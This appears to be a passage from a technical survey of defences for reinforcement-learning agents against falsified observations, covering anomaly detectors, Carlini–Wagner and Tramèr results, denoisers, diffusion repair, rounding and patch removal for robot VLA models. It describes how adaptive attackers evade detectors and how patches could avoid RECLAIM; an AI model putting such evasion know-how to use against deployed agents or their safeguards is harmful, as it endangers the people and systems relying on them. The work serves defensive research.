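The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Suppose "up" normally follows "up" 90% of the time and "down" follows it 10%, but in the current game each follows it half of the time. The KL divergence of the current pattern from the normal one is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

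In Pong, AD3 detected all five attacks on three types of agent without a false alarm. In Freeway, it did the same for 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, but in the worst case it caught only half of the attacks. Breakout was harder: for the DQN agent, 30% of the alarms were false under four of the attacks. Under the fifth, AD3 caught only 20% of the attacks, and 80% of its alarms were false.

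These results depend on several conditions:

- **The game must last long enough.** In Pong, AD3 skips the first 400 steps, or about 27 seconds of play. An attacked Breakout game can end after 112 steps.
- **The attack must change many actions.** In some Freeway games it changed only 20% to 30% of them, which left the pattern close to normal.
- **The attack must continue through the game.** An attacker who falsifies only a few decisive readings may leave the pattern almost unchanged.
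- **The defender must choose suitable settings.** Tekgul and colleagues picked the settings for each game and agent that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, which requires examples of attacks.

Because AD3 analyzes the whole sequence of actions, it cannot identify which readings to repair. Tekgul and colleagues suggest suspending the game after an alarm. In ten attacked games of Pong, AD3 always raised the alarm before the agent lost, so they recorded no losses, but the agent did not win those games either. Suspension also makes sense only when stopping is safe, which it may not be for a car on a motorway.

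*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a detector with a mathematical guarantee. The detector looks for deviations from the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The guarantee covers attackers who start before or after the detector does, and attackers who switch the attack on and off. However, it requires an "information advantage" condition, and the probability of detection becomes high only as the number of steps grows without bound, so an attacker might do serious damage before the alarm.

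Other detectors evaluate single steps. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives each step an uncertainty score, the variance of a statistical model's estimate. It is meant to find trained-in triggers, patterns that an attacker has taught the agent to respond to during training (see "Repairing corrupted training records and trained-in triggers"). The tests include three Atari games with perturbed images and four two-player games in which the opponent's moves act as the trigger. A learned denoiser can also score each reading, as the next section explains.

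### Measuring the curvature around a reading

An attacker who searches for a damaging perturbation may leave traces in the altered reading. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a detector that looks for these traces by slightly changing each reading and checking how the policy responds.

Let a* be the action that the agent prefers on the reading s. The detector uses the cost

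J(s) = −log π(a*|s)

which is close to zero when the agent is almost certain of a* and grows as it becomes less certain. The gradient ∇J(s) shows how the cost changes when each number in the reading changes slightly. The detector then does the following:

1. It calculates J(s) and its gradient.
2. It makes a small change to the reading, η = h · sign(∇J(s)) / ‖∇J(s)‖₂, where h is a small constant.
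3. It calculates the cost of a* on the changed reading, J(s + η).
4. It subtracts the cost that a straight-line estimate would predict: L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η].
5. It raises an alarm if L is more than t standard deviations from its average in a run without an attack.

L measures curvature. It is negative when the cost bends below the straight line and close to zero when the cost follows the line. Suppose the straight-line estimate is 0.12. An actual cost of 0.07 gives an L of −0.05, and an actual cost of 0.118 gives an L of −0.002. If L averages −0.05 without an attack, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a detector with t = 3 accepts the first reading and flags the second.

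Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that L was clearly negative for most true readings and higher for false ones. They explain the difference by how the attacker searches for a false reading. The attacker wants a reading close to the true one on which the agent strongly prefers a wrong action, so the search minimises J for the wrong action plus a penalty for distance, such as (c/2)‖s′ − s‖², where s is the true reading and s′ the false one. At a minimum of this sum, the sum cannot curve downwards in any direction, or the attacker could reduce it further. The penalty contributes a curvature of c, so the curvature of J must be at least −c. True readings have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights to suit many readings and does not adjust the readings themselves.

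Measuring the curvature in full would be impractical. Four Atari frames of 84 × 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, so the table of second derivatives would have almost 800 million entries. The detector needs only one gradient and two runs of the policy network, and it requires no examples of attacks.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it on seven Atari games against six attack methods, with a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of true readings. In every game, it detected more than 99% of the false readings from the simplest attack. Slower attacks that compute very small perturbations were harder to detect. The table shows the detection rates for one of them, and the rates when the attacker also tried to keep L low.

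| Game | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker tries to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| River Raid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

The detector still caught most of the false readings in five of the seven games. However, in Seaquest it missed more than 60%, and an agent that receives many false readings in a row may not survive that many misses. The test also favoured the defender, because Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only evasive attacks that lost no more than 10% of their effect on the agent. An attacker who accepted a larger loss might evade the detector more often.

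### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, have a discouraging history. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors other researchers had proposed over the previous year. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who does not know there is a detector, one who knows how the defender trained it but has no copy, and one who knows everything about it.

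An attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten detectors. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it only slightly more robust, and the other two helped only on simple images. The attacker's advantage is hard to remove because an attack already searches for an image that fools the classifier, and the attacker can add the detector's score to that search to find an image that fools both.

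A defender can easily overestimate a detector that has been tested only against weak attacks. One detector runs the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. On small colour photographs, it caught 95% of the attacks by an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, it still caught 60% of their images. They then changed the quantity that their search minimised, and 98% of their attacks succeeded. Their perturbations had to be about five times larger, but people still could not see them.

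Keeping the detector's details secret did not help much either. Attackers could train their own copy on similar data, make images that evaded it, and use those images against the real detector. Han and colleagues similarly found that an attacker can use a surrogate agent to mislead the real one.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers test detectors against strong attacks and against attackers who know the defence, and that they report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did all of this. Their detector still caught 86% to 99% of the false readings when they tried to evade it with a standard method from earlier work. The attack in the table, which they designed for their own detector, evaded it much more often.

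### Why detection is almost as hard as correction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing something is wrong with a reading is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to working out the right response.

Suppose a detector is reliable against perturbations of size up to ε. It accepts every true image and classifies it correctly. For any false image within ε of a true one, it either raises an alarm or still gives the right answer. The defender can use it to classify images correctly, without rejecting any, when the attacker's perturbations have a size of at most ε/2:

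1. If the detector accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of the one received until the detector accepts one, and use the answer for that image.

The search must succeed, because the true image is within ε/2 of the one received and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the true one and the detector accepted it, so the answer for it must be right.

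The same relation holds in error-correcting codes. If a sender writes every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 would take too long to be practical. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power, and the search needs no extra data. A surprisingly good detector would therefore imply a surprisingly good classifier. He checked the published claims for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time. One implied an accuracy of 75% against perturbations for which the best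 known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr thinks weak tests are a more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough, since most of the 14 papers did not consider attackers who adapt to the detector.

The proof also works in reverse. A defender can turn a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust to changes of up to ε, by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. Even without an attack, this detector rejects true images within ε/2 of a boundary between two answers, so its accuracy on true images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. On a standard set of small photographs, the best classifier at the time was about 79% accurate when attackers could change each pixel by up to 4/255. A detector built from it would be robust to changes of up to 8/255, but would reject or misclassify about 21% of true images.

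The proof carries over to an agent's readings if each true state has one right action. It holds for any standard measure of distance, including the number of flipped bits. On a computer network, a detector that was reliable against four flipped readings could therefore be used to choose the right action reliably, though slowly, after two. Using earlier frames does not remove the difficulty, because they would help correction as much as detection. The proof does not cover detectors such as AD3, which evaluate a whole run rather than a single reading.

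### Making evasion costly

Lin and colleagues reply that an attacker on an agent faces obstacles that an attacker on an image classifier does not. The attacker cannot change frames that the agent has already stored, so fooling the predictor as well as the policy means starting several steps early, which gives the defender more chances to notice. They also knew of no way to make a predictor produce a frame that misleads a separate policy network. The results with universal perturbations weaken this argument, because those attacks falsify every frame and still got past visual foresight.

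Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that evading detection makes an attack less effective. In their tests, perturbations that were harder to detect changed the agent's action less often. Their theory predicts some conflict between evading detection and changing the action, but its limit on curvature applies to an attacker who considers only the agent's action and the size of the perturbation. The limit need not hold for an attacker who also tries to keep L low. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore mainly experimental, and a better attack could weaken it.

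Tekgul and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker could avoid detection by AD3 by falsifying fewer readings, but would then do less harm. The harm can still be severe. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, attacks at a quarter of the steps cut an undefended DQN's score in RoadRunner from 13,500 to 160 or less. Those tests did not include AD3, so they do not show whether it would have caught the attacks.

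Another response is to assume that the attacker will adapt. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats detection as a game between two learning agents. The attacker falsifies traffic readings for each road to send vehicles on slower routes. The defender decides at each step whether the readings are false, and tries to keep total travel time low. Each side learns its best response to the other. The defender is also penalized for every false alarm, so it cannot do well by distrusting every reading. A detector trained this way has practice against attackers that try to evade it, but its strength still depends on how good those attackers were.

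## Rebuilding a reading with a learned denoiser

When a detector flags a reading, the agent still needs an observation to act on. Visual foresight discards the suspect frame and uses a prediction instead. This wastes information, because an attacker with a small perturbation budget leaves most of a reading close to the truth. A denoiser is a neural network trained to remove the perturbation from the suspect reading.

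### One network to detect and another to repair

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents such a defence for five simulated walking and running robots. Each reading is a list of 11 to 376 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The defence places two networks, a detector and a denoiser, in front of the agent's trained policy and leaves the policy unchanged.

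Both networks are autoencoders, which compress their input into a code and then rebuild a reading from it. They are also recurrent, meaning that they carry information forward from earlier readings and use it to process each new one. The code is partly random, because the first half of the network calculates an average and a spread, and the second half rebuilds the reading from a random draw from a distribution with that average and spread.

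The defender sets up and uses the two networks as follows:

1. Run the agent without an attack and record its readings. Xiong and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs of 1,000 readings each for three of the robots, and 20,000 runs for the other two.
2. Train the detector to reproduce these true readings.
3. Compute attacks on the recorded readings. Train the denoiser to turn the attacked readings back into the true ones, and to leave true readings as they are.
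4. After deployment, pass each new reading through the detector. If any number in the rebuilt reading differs from the one received by more than a threshold, give the agent the denoiser's output. Otherwise, give it the reading as received.

The detector has learned to reproduce only true sequences, so it tends to reproduce false readings badly. It is trained without attacks, but Xiong and colleagues used attacks to choose the threshold. They first made sure that the detector caught almost every attack, then looked for the best balance between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

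Step 3 is the main practical advantage over ATLA, which attacks the agent while it is moving. A real robot might fall and break during such training. Here the attacks exist only in stored data, which avoids that risk.

This works only for attacks computable from a single reading. Xiong and colleagues used two of these. The "opposite" attack searches for the perturbation that changes the agent's action the most, and the "Q-function" attack searches for the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. They kept two other attacks for testing, because both require running the robot under attack. The "optimal" attack is the learned attacker from the ATLA paper. The "enchanting" attack plans a series of harmful actions and then falsifies the readings to make the agent take them.

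Training can also penalise the denoiser for any difference between the agent's action on the repaired reading and its action without an attack. This puts more weight on correcting errors that change what the agent does.

### How much reward the defence saved

The attacker could change each number in a reading by at most 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the robot, and attacked only when the agent's expected future reward was low. Xiong and colleagues defended two agents per robot, one trained with the learning method TD3 and the other with PPO. The TD3 agent always takes the same action on the same reading, while the PPO agent varies its actions randomly around a preferred one. The table shows the agents' rewards under the optimal attack.

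| Robot | TD3, no defence | TD3, with defence | PPO, no defence | PPO, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 2,814 | 247 | 3,068 |
| Walker2d | 187 | 4,772 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,017 | 8,174 | 833 | 3,765 |
| Ant | −893 | 2,809 | 558 | 4,574 |
| Humanoid | 585 | 5,130 | 415 | 3,630 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of robot, agent and attack, but by very different amounts. Under attack, the defended Hopper TD3 agent kept about 80% of the reward it got with the defence running and no attack, while the Walker2d PPO agent kept only 35%. Against the enchanting attack, the defence only raised the Walker2d PPO agent's reward from 1,582 to 1,741.

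The denoiser did worst, relative to the reward earned without an attack, for the Ant PPO agent under the Q-function attack. The agent's reward rose from −157 to 1,042, less than a fifth of its unattacked reward. The denoiser had trained on this attack, so the poor result cannot be due to the attack being unfamiliar.

The defence gave a higher reward than ATLA under the worst of the four attacks for five of the ten agents, and four of those five were TD3 agents. This is a respectable result for a method that never attacks a moving robot, but it does not show that repairing readings works better than training the agent to tolerate false ones.

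Xiong and colleagues also proved that if small changes in a reading cause only small changes in the agent's action, the loss of value is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error. But they measured its average error, which can be low even when a few errors are large. Under the opposite attack, the average was 0.022 to 0.057 per number, less than half the largest change the attacker could make.

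### Was the adaptive attack strong enough?

In the tests so far, the attacker did not know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with access to both networks. This attacker looks for perturbations that get past the detector and still mislead the agent after denoising.

The largest loss was 28%, for the Ant TD3 agent under the opposite attack. In 23 of the 40 combinations, the agent earned more under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one, including 63% more for the Hopper TD3 agent under the opposite attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector at the same time when both networks in the defence behave partly at random.

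The increases also suggest that the attack was too weak. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as much harm. Unless the higher reward is due to chance, the attacker's search missed a better attack. The 28% loss is therefore not a reliable estimate of the worst case.

The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of how the attacker deals with the detector. In the main text, the attacker tries to reduce the gap between the false reading and the detector's reconstruction of it, which is the right way to avoid an alarm. In the appendix, the attacker tries to increase the gap between the reconstruction and the true reading, which would tend to cause an alarm. For example, if the attacker can change each number by at most 0.1 and the reconstruction is 0.5 away from the true reading, the reconstruction must be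 at least 0.4 away from the false reading. It is unclear which version the experiments used.

Randomness does not reliably stop attackers either. Carlini and Wagner defeated an image detector that relied on it, and an attacker can average over many random draws to find perturbations that usually work.

### Repair by diffusion

Xiong and colleagues' denoiser learns from examples of attacks, so it may do badly against attacks unlike those examples. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can learn from true readings alone. The defender adds random noise to these readings and trains the model to remove it.

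The noise goes in over many small steps. Let x₀ be a true reading and let β₁, β₂ and so on be small numbers that set the amount of noise at each step. Then

xᵢ = √(1−βᵢ) xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ z

where z is a fresh list of random numbers from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. After enough steps, nothing of the original reading is left. The defender can also jump straight to any step:

xᵢ = √Aᵢ x₀ + √(1−Aᵢ) z, where Aᵢ = (1−β₁)(1−β₂)…(1−βᵢ)

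During training, the network receives xᵢ and the step number i and produces an estimate ẑ of the noise. Training makes the squared difference between ẑ and z as small as possible. The trained network can then run the process in reverse:

xᵢ₋₁ = [xᵢ − βᵢẑ/√(1−Aᵢ)] / √(1−βᵢ) + σᵢz′

Here z′ is a little new random noise and σᵢ sets its size, which is zero at the last step.

An image generator starts from pure noise and runs all the reverse steps. A defender who wants to repair a reading starts from the reading itself, because most of it is already right:

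1. Add a small amount of random noise to the suspect reading.
2. Treat the result as an early xᵢ, with only a little noise in it, and run the last few reverse steps down to x₀.

The added noise helps because it partly masks the attacker's pattern, and the network has learned to remove random noise, not perturbations designed to fool a policy. Some of the pattern may survive if there is too little noise, but too much may cause the network to erase real details, such as the ball in a video game, and fill in something else.

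At low noise levels, even a fairly large error in the network's noise estimate causes only a small error in the repaired pixel. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.60, A is 0.99 and the random draw z is 0.5. The noisy brightness is √0.99 × 0.60 + √0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.647. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the repaired brightness is (0.647 − 0.1 × 0.5)/√0.99 = 0.60. If it estimates 0.4 instead of 0.5, the repaired brightness is 0.61.

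### Why small pixel changes are easy to undo

Diffusion repair pushes a reading towards the kind the network saw in training, so it works best when the false reading is unlike anything the agent could really encounter. Sun and Zheng (2024) point out in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* that most pixel attacks on video games produce such readings.

In Pong, for example, a white bar on the screen always has a brightness of 236 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who changes each pixel by up to 15 turns the bar into a mix of values between 221 and 251. No real Pong frame contains such a bar, so the network can recognise the changes as noise. The perturbation also doesn't move the ball or the paddles, so the frame closest to the attacked one that the game could produce is usually the true one.

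Other readings offer no such clue. Sun and Zheng also used a simple world in which the agent's reading is its two map coordinates. If the agent is at (3.2, 5.0) and the attacker changes the reading to (3.6, 5.0), the false position is also one where the agent could be. They found that true and false readings had very similar distributions, which makes it hard for a diffusion model to learn which way to move a reading.

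An attacker can create the same difficulty with images by showing a frame that the game could produce, but with the ball somewhere else. The SHIFT attack, from *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a diffusion model to make such frames (see "Inferring the true state from history and spare sensors").

### Choosing an action from several repairs

The reverse steps include random noise, so repairing the same reading twice can give two different results. Sun and Zheng use this in their defence DP-DQN. It produces four repaired versions of each reading and treats them as the belief set M. It then picks the action

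a = argmax over a of min over m in M of Q(m, a)

This means that the agent finds the lowest Q-value of each action across the four candidates and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose the candidates give these Q-values:

| Candidate | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Lowest | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 6.75 | 5.5 |

The agent moves down because its worst outcome is then 5 instead of 1. If the fourth candidate is a bad repair, the agent loses some reward by being this cautious.

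The agent also uses this rule while learning. The defender takes an ordinary trained DQN and trains it for another million frames with simulated attacks of up to 1/255 per pixel. The simulated attacker uses only the Q-values and does not account for the diffusion model. The training records contain repaired versions of the true frames instead of the originals. Sun and Zheng found that this narrows the gap between what the agent learns from and what it later sees.

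Sun and Zheng tested each part of the defence separately in Pong to see which one matters. The attacker used PA-AD, a strong attack trained by reinforcement learning, and could change each pixel by up to 15/255. The worst-case choice alone scored −21. Diffusion repair alone, with a single repaired frame and an ordinary DQN, scored 18.8. The two together scored 19.3, while SA-DQN scored −20.

Diffusion repair therefore accounted for almost all of the gain. The worst-case choice added half a point, which is less than the variation between games. The test of the worst-case choice alone was also hard, because it drew its candidates at random from the images within 15/255 of the false frame. All of these would still contain noise, so the agent had no clean frame to evaluate. The worst-case choice may matter more when the candidates show different situations, such as different positions on a map.

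Sun and Zheng also proved a limit on the cost of caution, for a simplified version without diffusion. The true state and the worst state the agent imagines are both within ε of the reading, so they can be up to 2ε apart. The limit on the resulting loss is

[(1+γ)/(1−γ)²] × 2εγ[L + P·|S|·R/(1−γ)]

where L and P measure how quickly the rewards and the transition probabilities change from one state to the next, |S| is the number of states and R is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, the first factor alone is 19,900. The limit also grows with the number of states, which is astronomical for images, so it says little about Pong.

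#### Settings and speed

Sun and Zheng describe their diffusion repair as independent of the attack budget, because the same trained policy worked against attacks of every size they tried. However, they adjusted the repair to the attack size in the Pong test above, using 10 reverse steps against attacks of up to 3/255 and 30 against attacks of 15/255. The Pong version also left out the added noise, so its high scores came from the reverse steps alone. In Freeway, extra steps did not lower the score, which suggests that a defender who is unsure of the attack budget can use more steps (see "When the defender assumes the wrong budget").

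With the extra steps, this version processed only 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A faster version reached 93 frames per second using progressive distillation, which repeatedly trains a new network to do the work of two reverse steps in one. Its scores in Pong varied more from game to game, and Sun and Zheng suspect that its repairs are less accurate. They also chose its settings, including the amount of added noise, separately for each type and size of attack, which a real defender could not do.

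### Using recent readings and actions in the repair

The position example shows why a single reading may not be enough. If the agent was at (2.7, 5.0) a moment ago and moved 0.5 to the right, (3.2, 5.0) is much more likely than (3.6, 5.0). *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion model that takes this kind of evidence into account.

DMBP protects agents that learned from a fixed set of records, without practising in the real environment, and so cannot train against a live attacker. At each time step, its network uses the suspect reading, the agent's last action and the previously repaired readings to estimate the noise, then runs the reverse steps to remove it. The agent acts on the repaired reading, which is also used in the next repair.

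Yang and Xu made several changes to suit the method to robot readings, where small errors can matter a great deal:

- The network trains only on small and medium amounts of noise, because it never has to create a reading from nothing.
- A separate part of the network summarises the history, and the most recent repaired reading also goes in directly, because it is the best guide to the current one.
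- DMBP repairs each reading 50 times in parallel and uses the average, which makes an implausible result less likely.

The biggest danger is that errors build up. A slightly wrong repair becomes evidence for the next one, which may be a little worse, and so on. Ordinary training does not prepare the network for this, because it always supplies the true history. Yang and Xu therefore train the network on several steps in a row. At the first step it gets the true history, and at later steps it gets its own repairs. The quantity that training minimises is the sum of the squared errors at all these steps:

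‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖² + ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + … + ‖ẑₜ₊ₘ₋₁ − zₜ₊ₘ₋₁‖²

where m is the number of steps in a row. The network can make this sum small only if it also gives good estimates when the history is slightly wrong.

DMBP can also fill in missing numbers, for example when a sensor fails. At each reverse step, it takes the known numbers from the actual reading, with the right amount of noise added, and the missing ones from the network's output. It combines the two and repeats the step several times to make them consistent. A defender who knows which sensor's reading an attacker has altered could use the same procedure to discard that reading and reconstruct it from the other sensors.

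Yang and Xu report that DMBP makes existing agents much more robust to both random noise and deliberate attacks, but later work has found limits. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) combined DMBP with a forecasting method to handle readings with an unknown offset. DMBP did poorly without adjustment because it relies on knowing the true state at the start. This makes sense, because a history that begins with a false reading can lend support to more false readings. The user also had to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and amount of noise, so the paper reports the best results from a range of settings. *ADG* (2025) notes that DMBP also needs clean training records and repairs only the readings that arrive after training (see "Repairing corrupted training records and trained-in triggers").

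### Rounding readings instead of repairing them

A defender can also reduce the effect of perturbations without trying to recover the true reading. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) rounds every number in a reading to the nearest of a few allowed values. The agent both learns from and acts on the rounded readings. If the true reading and the false one round to the same values, the attack has no effect.

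Suppose the allowed values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the attacker can change a number by up to 0.05. A true reading of 0.42 rounds to 0.4, and so does every false reading between 0.37 and 0.47. But a true reading of 0.58 is close to the boundary at 0.6. The attacker can change it to 0.63, which rounds to 0.8 instead of 0.4. The rounding has turned a change of 0.05 into a change of 0.4. Fewer allowed values mean fewer boundaries, but the agent loses more detail.

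An older technique, bit-depth reduction, spaces the allowed values evenly. Luu and colleagues instead learn a separate set of values for each number in the reading, with more values where readings are common. The values change slowly while the agent is still performing badly, because its readings may be quite different from a skilled agent's.

The robustness score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the average reward over a range of attack sizes. Across five simulated robot tasks and three kinds of attack, learned rounding raised the average score by 11 points and evenly spaced rounding by 6. In Pong, with attacks of up to 5/255 per pixel, an agent scored −21 with no defense, 14.7 with evenly spaced rounding and 20.4 with learned rounding. Neither kind of rounding worked on its own when the attack was twice as large. In Freeway, the two performed almost equally well.

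Rounding also added only about 5% to the training time of the robot agents, and it is easy to combine with methods that teach an agent to tolerate false readings. When Luu and colleagues added learned rounding to training with a penalty similar to SA-DQN's, the average score rose in all five robot tasks. In a pole-balancing task, however, rounding alone scored higher than the combination (95.3 versus 85.8).

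Luu and colleagues argue that rounding is harder to attack than a denoiser. Many attacks work out how a small change to the input affects the output. Rounding hides this because most small changes have no effect, whereas a neural denoiser is a smooth function that the attacker can use. But an attacker can get around rounding by ignoring it while searching for a perturbation. The rounding method is itself trained in a similar way, with corrections passed back as if the rounding had changed nothing.

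### Patches in a robot's camera view

All the attacks described so far change a reading slightly. An adversarial patch covers a small part of the camera image with a pattern that can look like anything. Patches threaten vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The defender has to find the patch and edit it out, because removing faint noise from the whole image will not help.

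Some defences avoid this problem by retraining the model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) trains the part of the model that processes images to give similar results with and without a patch. Other defences use extra models to repair the image. PAD uses a separate network to outline the patch before removing it, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find the patch and restore the image behind it. BYOVLA uses other models to identify parts of the scene that do not matter for the task, checks whether changing them affects the robot's actions, and paints over those that do.

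Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, developed a repair method that needs neither retraining nor an extra model. It uses the VLA model's attention, which measures how much weight the model gives to each part of the image. A patch often attracts a lot of attention, but so do the robot's gripper and the object it is handling. RECLAIM tries to tell them apart as follows:

1. Find regions that attract steady attention over time. Reduce the scores of regions where the robot's arm and gripper should appear, which RECLAIM calculates from the joint angles and the position of the camera.
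2. Try several edits on each remaining region, and run the model on each edited image.
3. Keep an edit only if it clearly reduces the attention on that region and a different kind of edit has a similar effect on attention in the rest of the image.
4. Among these edits, prefer those that reduce attention the most and make the model more certain of its next action. If no edit passes the checks, leave the image alone.
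5. Remember recent edits and test them again as the robot moves, because the scene changes.

For example, an edit that lowers a region's share of the model's attention from 30% to 6% reduces that share by 80%. Unlike the inversion defence, RECLAIM can leave some readings unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA model, with 40 simulated tasks. Under an attack designed to make the robot's actions as wrong as possible, the undefended robot never succeeded. With RECLAIM it succeeded in 52.9% of attempts, compared with 40.8% for a faster version of PAD. Against four different attacks, with the same settings, the success rate ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. The paper also reports that the robot succeeded at least once on 95% of the tasks, but this measure is generous because the robot still failed in about half of its attempts.

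RECLAIM takes an average of 0.55 seconds per step, 77% less than PAD. This still limits the robot to about two decisions per second, which may be too slow for work near people or moving objects.

The method also depends on where the model's attention goes. An attacker who knew this could look for a patch that misleads the model without attracting much attention, or one that sits next to the gripper, where RECLAIM treats high attention as normal. RECLAIM also requires correct joint angles and camera position. If an attacker could falsify both the joint angles and the image, RECLAIM would locate the arm in the wrong place and might edit out the gripper instead of the patch.

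## Inferring the true state from history and spare sensors

Denoising works poorly when a false reading, such as a shifted map position, looks as natural as the true one. But the agent's earlier readings and actions limit where it can be now, and other sensors may measure the same quantity.

### Ruling out positions step by step

Sun and Zheng use the agent's history to shrink the belief set, the set of true states that the defender still considers possible. The defender needs to know the attack budget ε and which states can follow each action. The procedure is:

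1. When the first reading arrives, put every state within ε of it into the belief set.
2. After each action, replace the belief set with all the states that the agent could have reached from any member of the set by taking that action.
3. When the next reading arrives, discard every state that is more than ε away from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the agent runs.

In symbols, if Mₜ is the belief set at step t, aₜ the action and ŝₜ₊₁ the next reading, then

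Mₜ₊₁ = {s′ : p(s′|s,aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ} ∩ {s′ : ‖s′ − ŝₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε}

Suppose a robot drives to the right along a corridor of numbered squares. Each move takes it one or two squares, because its wheels sometimes slip. The attacker can shift the reported position by up to two squares. The robot starts on square 10 and moves to square 11 and then to square 13.

| | True position | Reading | Reachable squares | Squares within 2 of the reading | Belief set |
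|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 12 | any | 10 to 14 | 10 to 14 |
| After the first move | 11 | 10 | 11 to 16 | 8 to 12 | 11 and 12 |
| After the second move | 13 | 15 | 12 to 14 | 13 to 17 | 13 and 14 |

The last reading alone would leave five possible squares, but the history leaves only two.

The attacker made this easy by reporting positions that were too far right, then too far left, then too far right again. An attacker who always adds two squares would report 12, 13 and 15. The belief sets would then be 10 to 14, 11 to 15 and 13 to 17, so the defender would still have five candidates after every move. History is much less useful against false readings that move along with the agent than against ones that contradict each other. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that exploits or manipulates the belief set.

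If ε and the rules of movement are correct, the belief set always contains the true state. It contains the first true state because that state is within ε of the first reading, and it contains each later one because the agent can reach it from the previous true state and it is within ε of the new reading. But if the attacker can exceed ε, the defender may discard the true state and build every later belief set on the wrong candidates (see "When the defender assumes the wrong budget"). Sometimes the defender will notice because no candidate is left. If the robot's next reading were 20, for example, no square would be both reachable and within two of the reading, so ε or the rules of movement must be wrong.

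### Approximating the belief set with 30 guesses

A defender can list every possible square in a short corridor, but not every possible state when positions are continuous or readings contain many numbers. Sun and Zheng therefore developed BP-DQN, which approximates the belief set with a particle filter. The filter keeps weighted guesses, called particles, and a recurrent neural network updates them after each reading and action. BP-DQN turns each of 30 particles into a predicted state. Like DP-DQN, it then chooses the action whose lowest Q-value across these states is highest.

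The defender first trains the particle filter on 30 runs in which both the agent and a simulated attacker act at random. The rest of the training is much like DP-DQN's, but it uses belief sets from the filter instead of repaired frames.

The test environment, called Gridworld, is a 10 × 10 map with walls, a piece of gold and a bomb. The agent moves 0.5 units at a time in one of eight directions. It earns 200 points for reaching the gold and loses 50 for reaching the bomb and 1 for every step. The run ends when the agent reaches either object or has taken 100 steps. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can shift the reported position by as much as a full move.

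Sun and Zheng tested the two parts of BP-DQN separately against projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the reading in small steps that lower the agent's expected reward, and pulls the reading back whenever the total change exceeds ε.

| Defence under PGD, ε = 0.5 | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case choice alone | −71 | 91 |
| One predicted state alone | 45.7 | 134 |
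| Both (BP-DQN) | 176 | 16 |

Each of these averages comes from ten runs. An agent that finds neither object scores −100, so one success and nine failures would give an average of about −71. An average of 45.7 would fit an agent that found the gold in about half of its runs.

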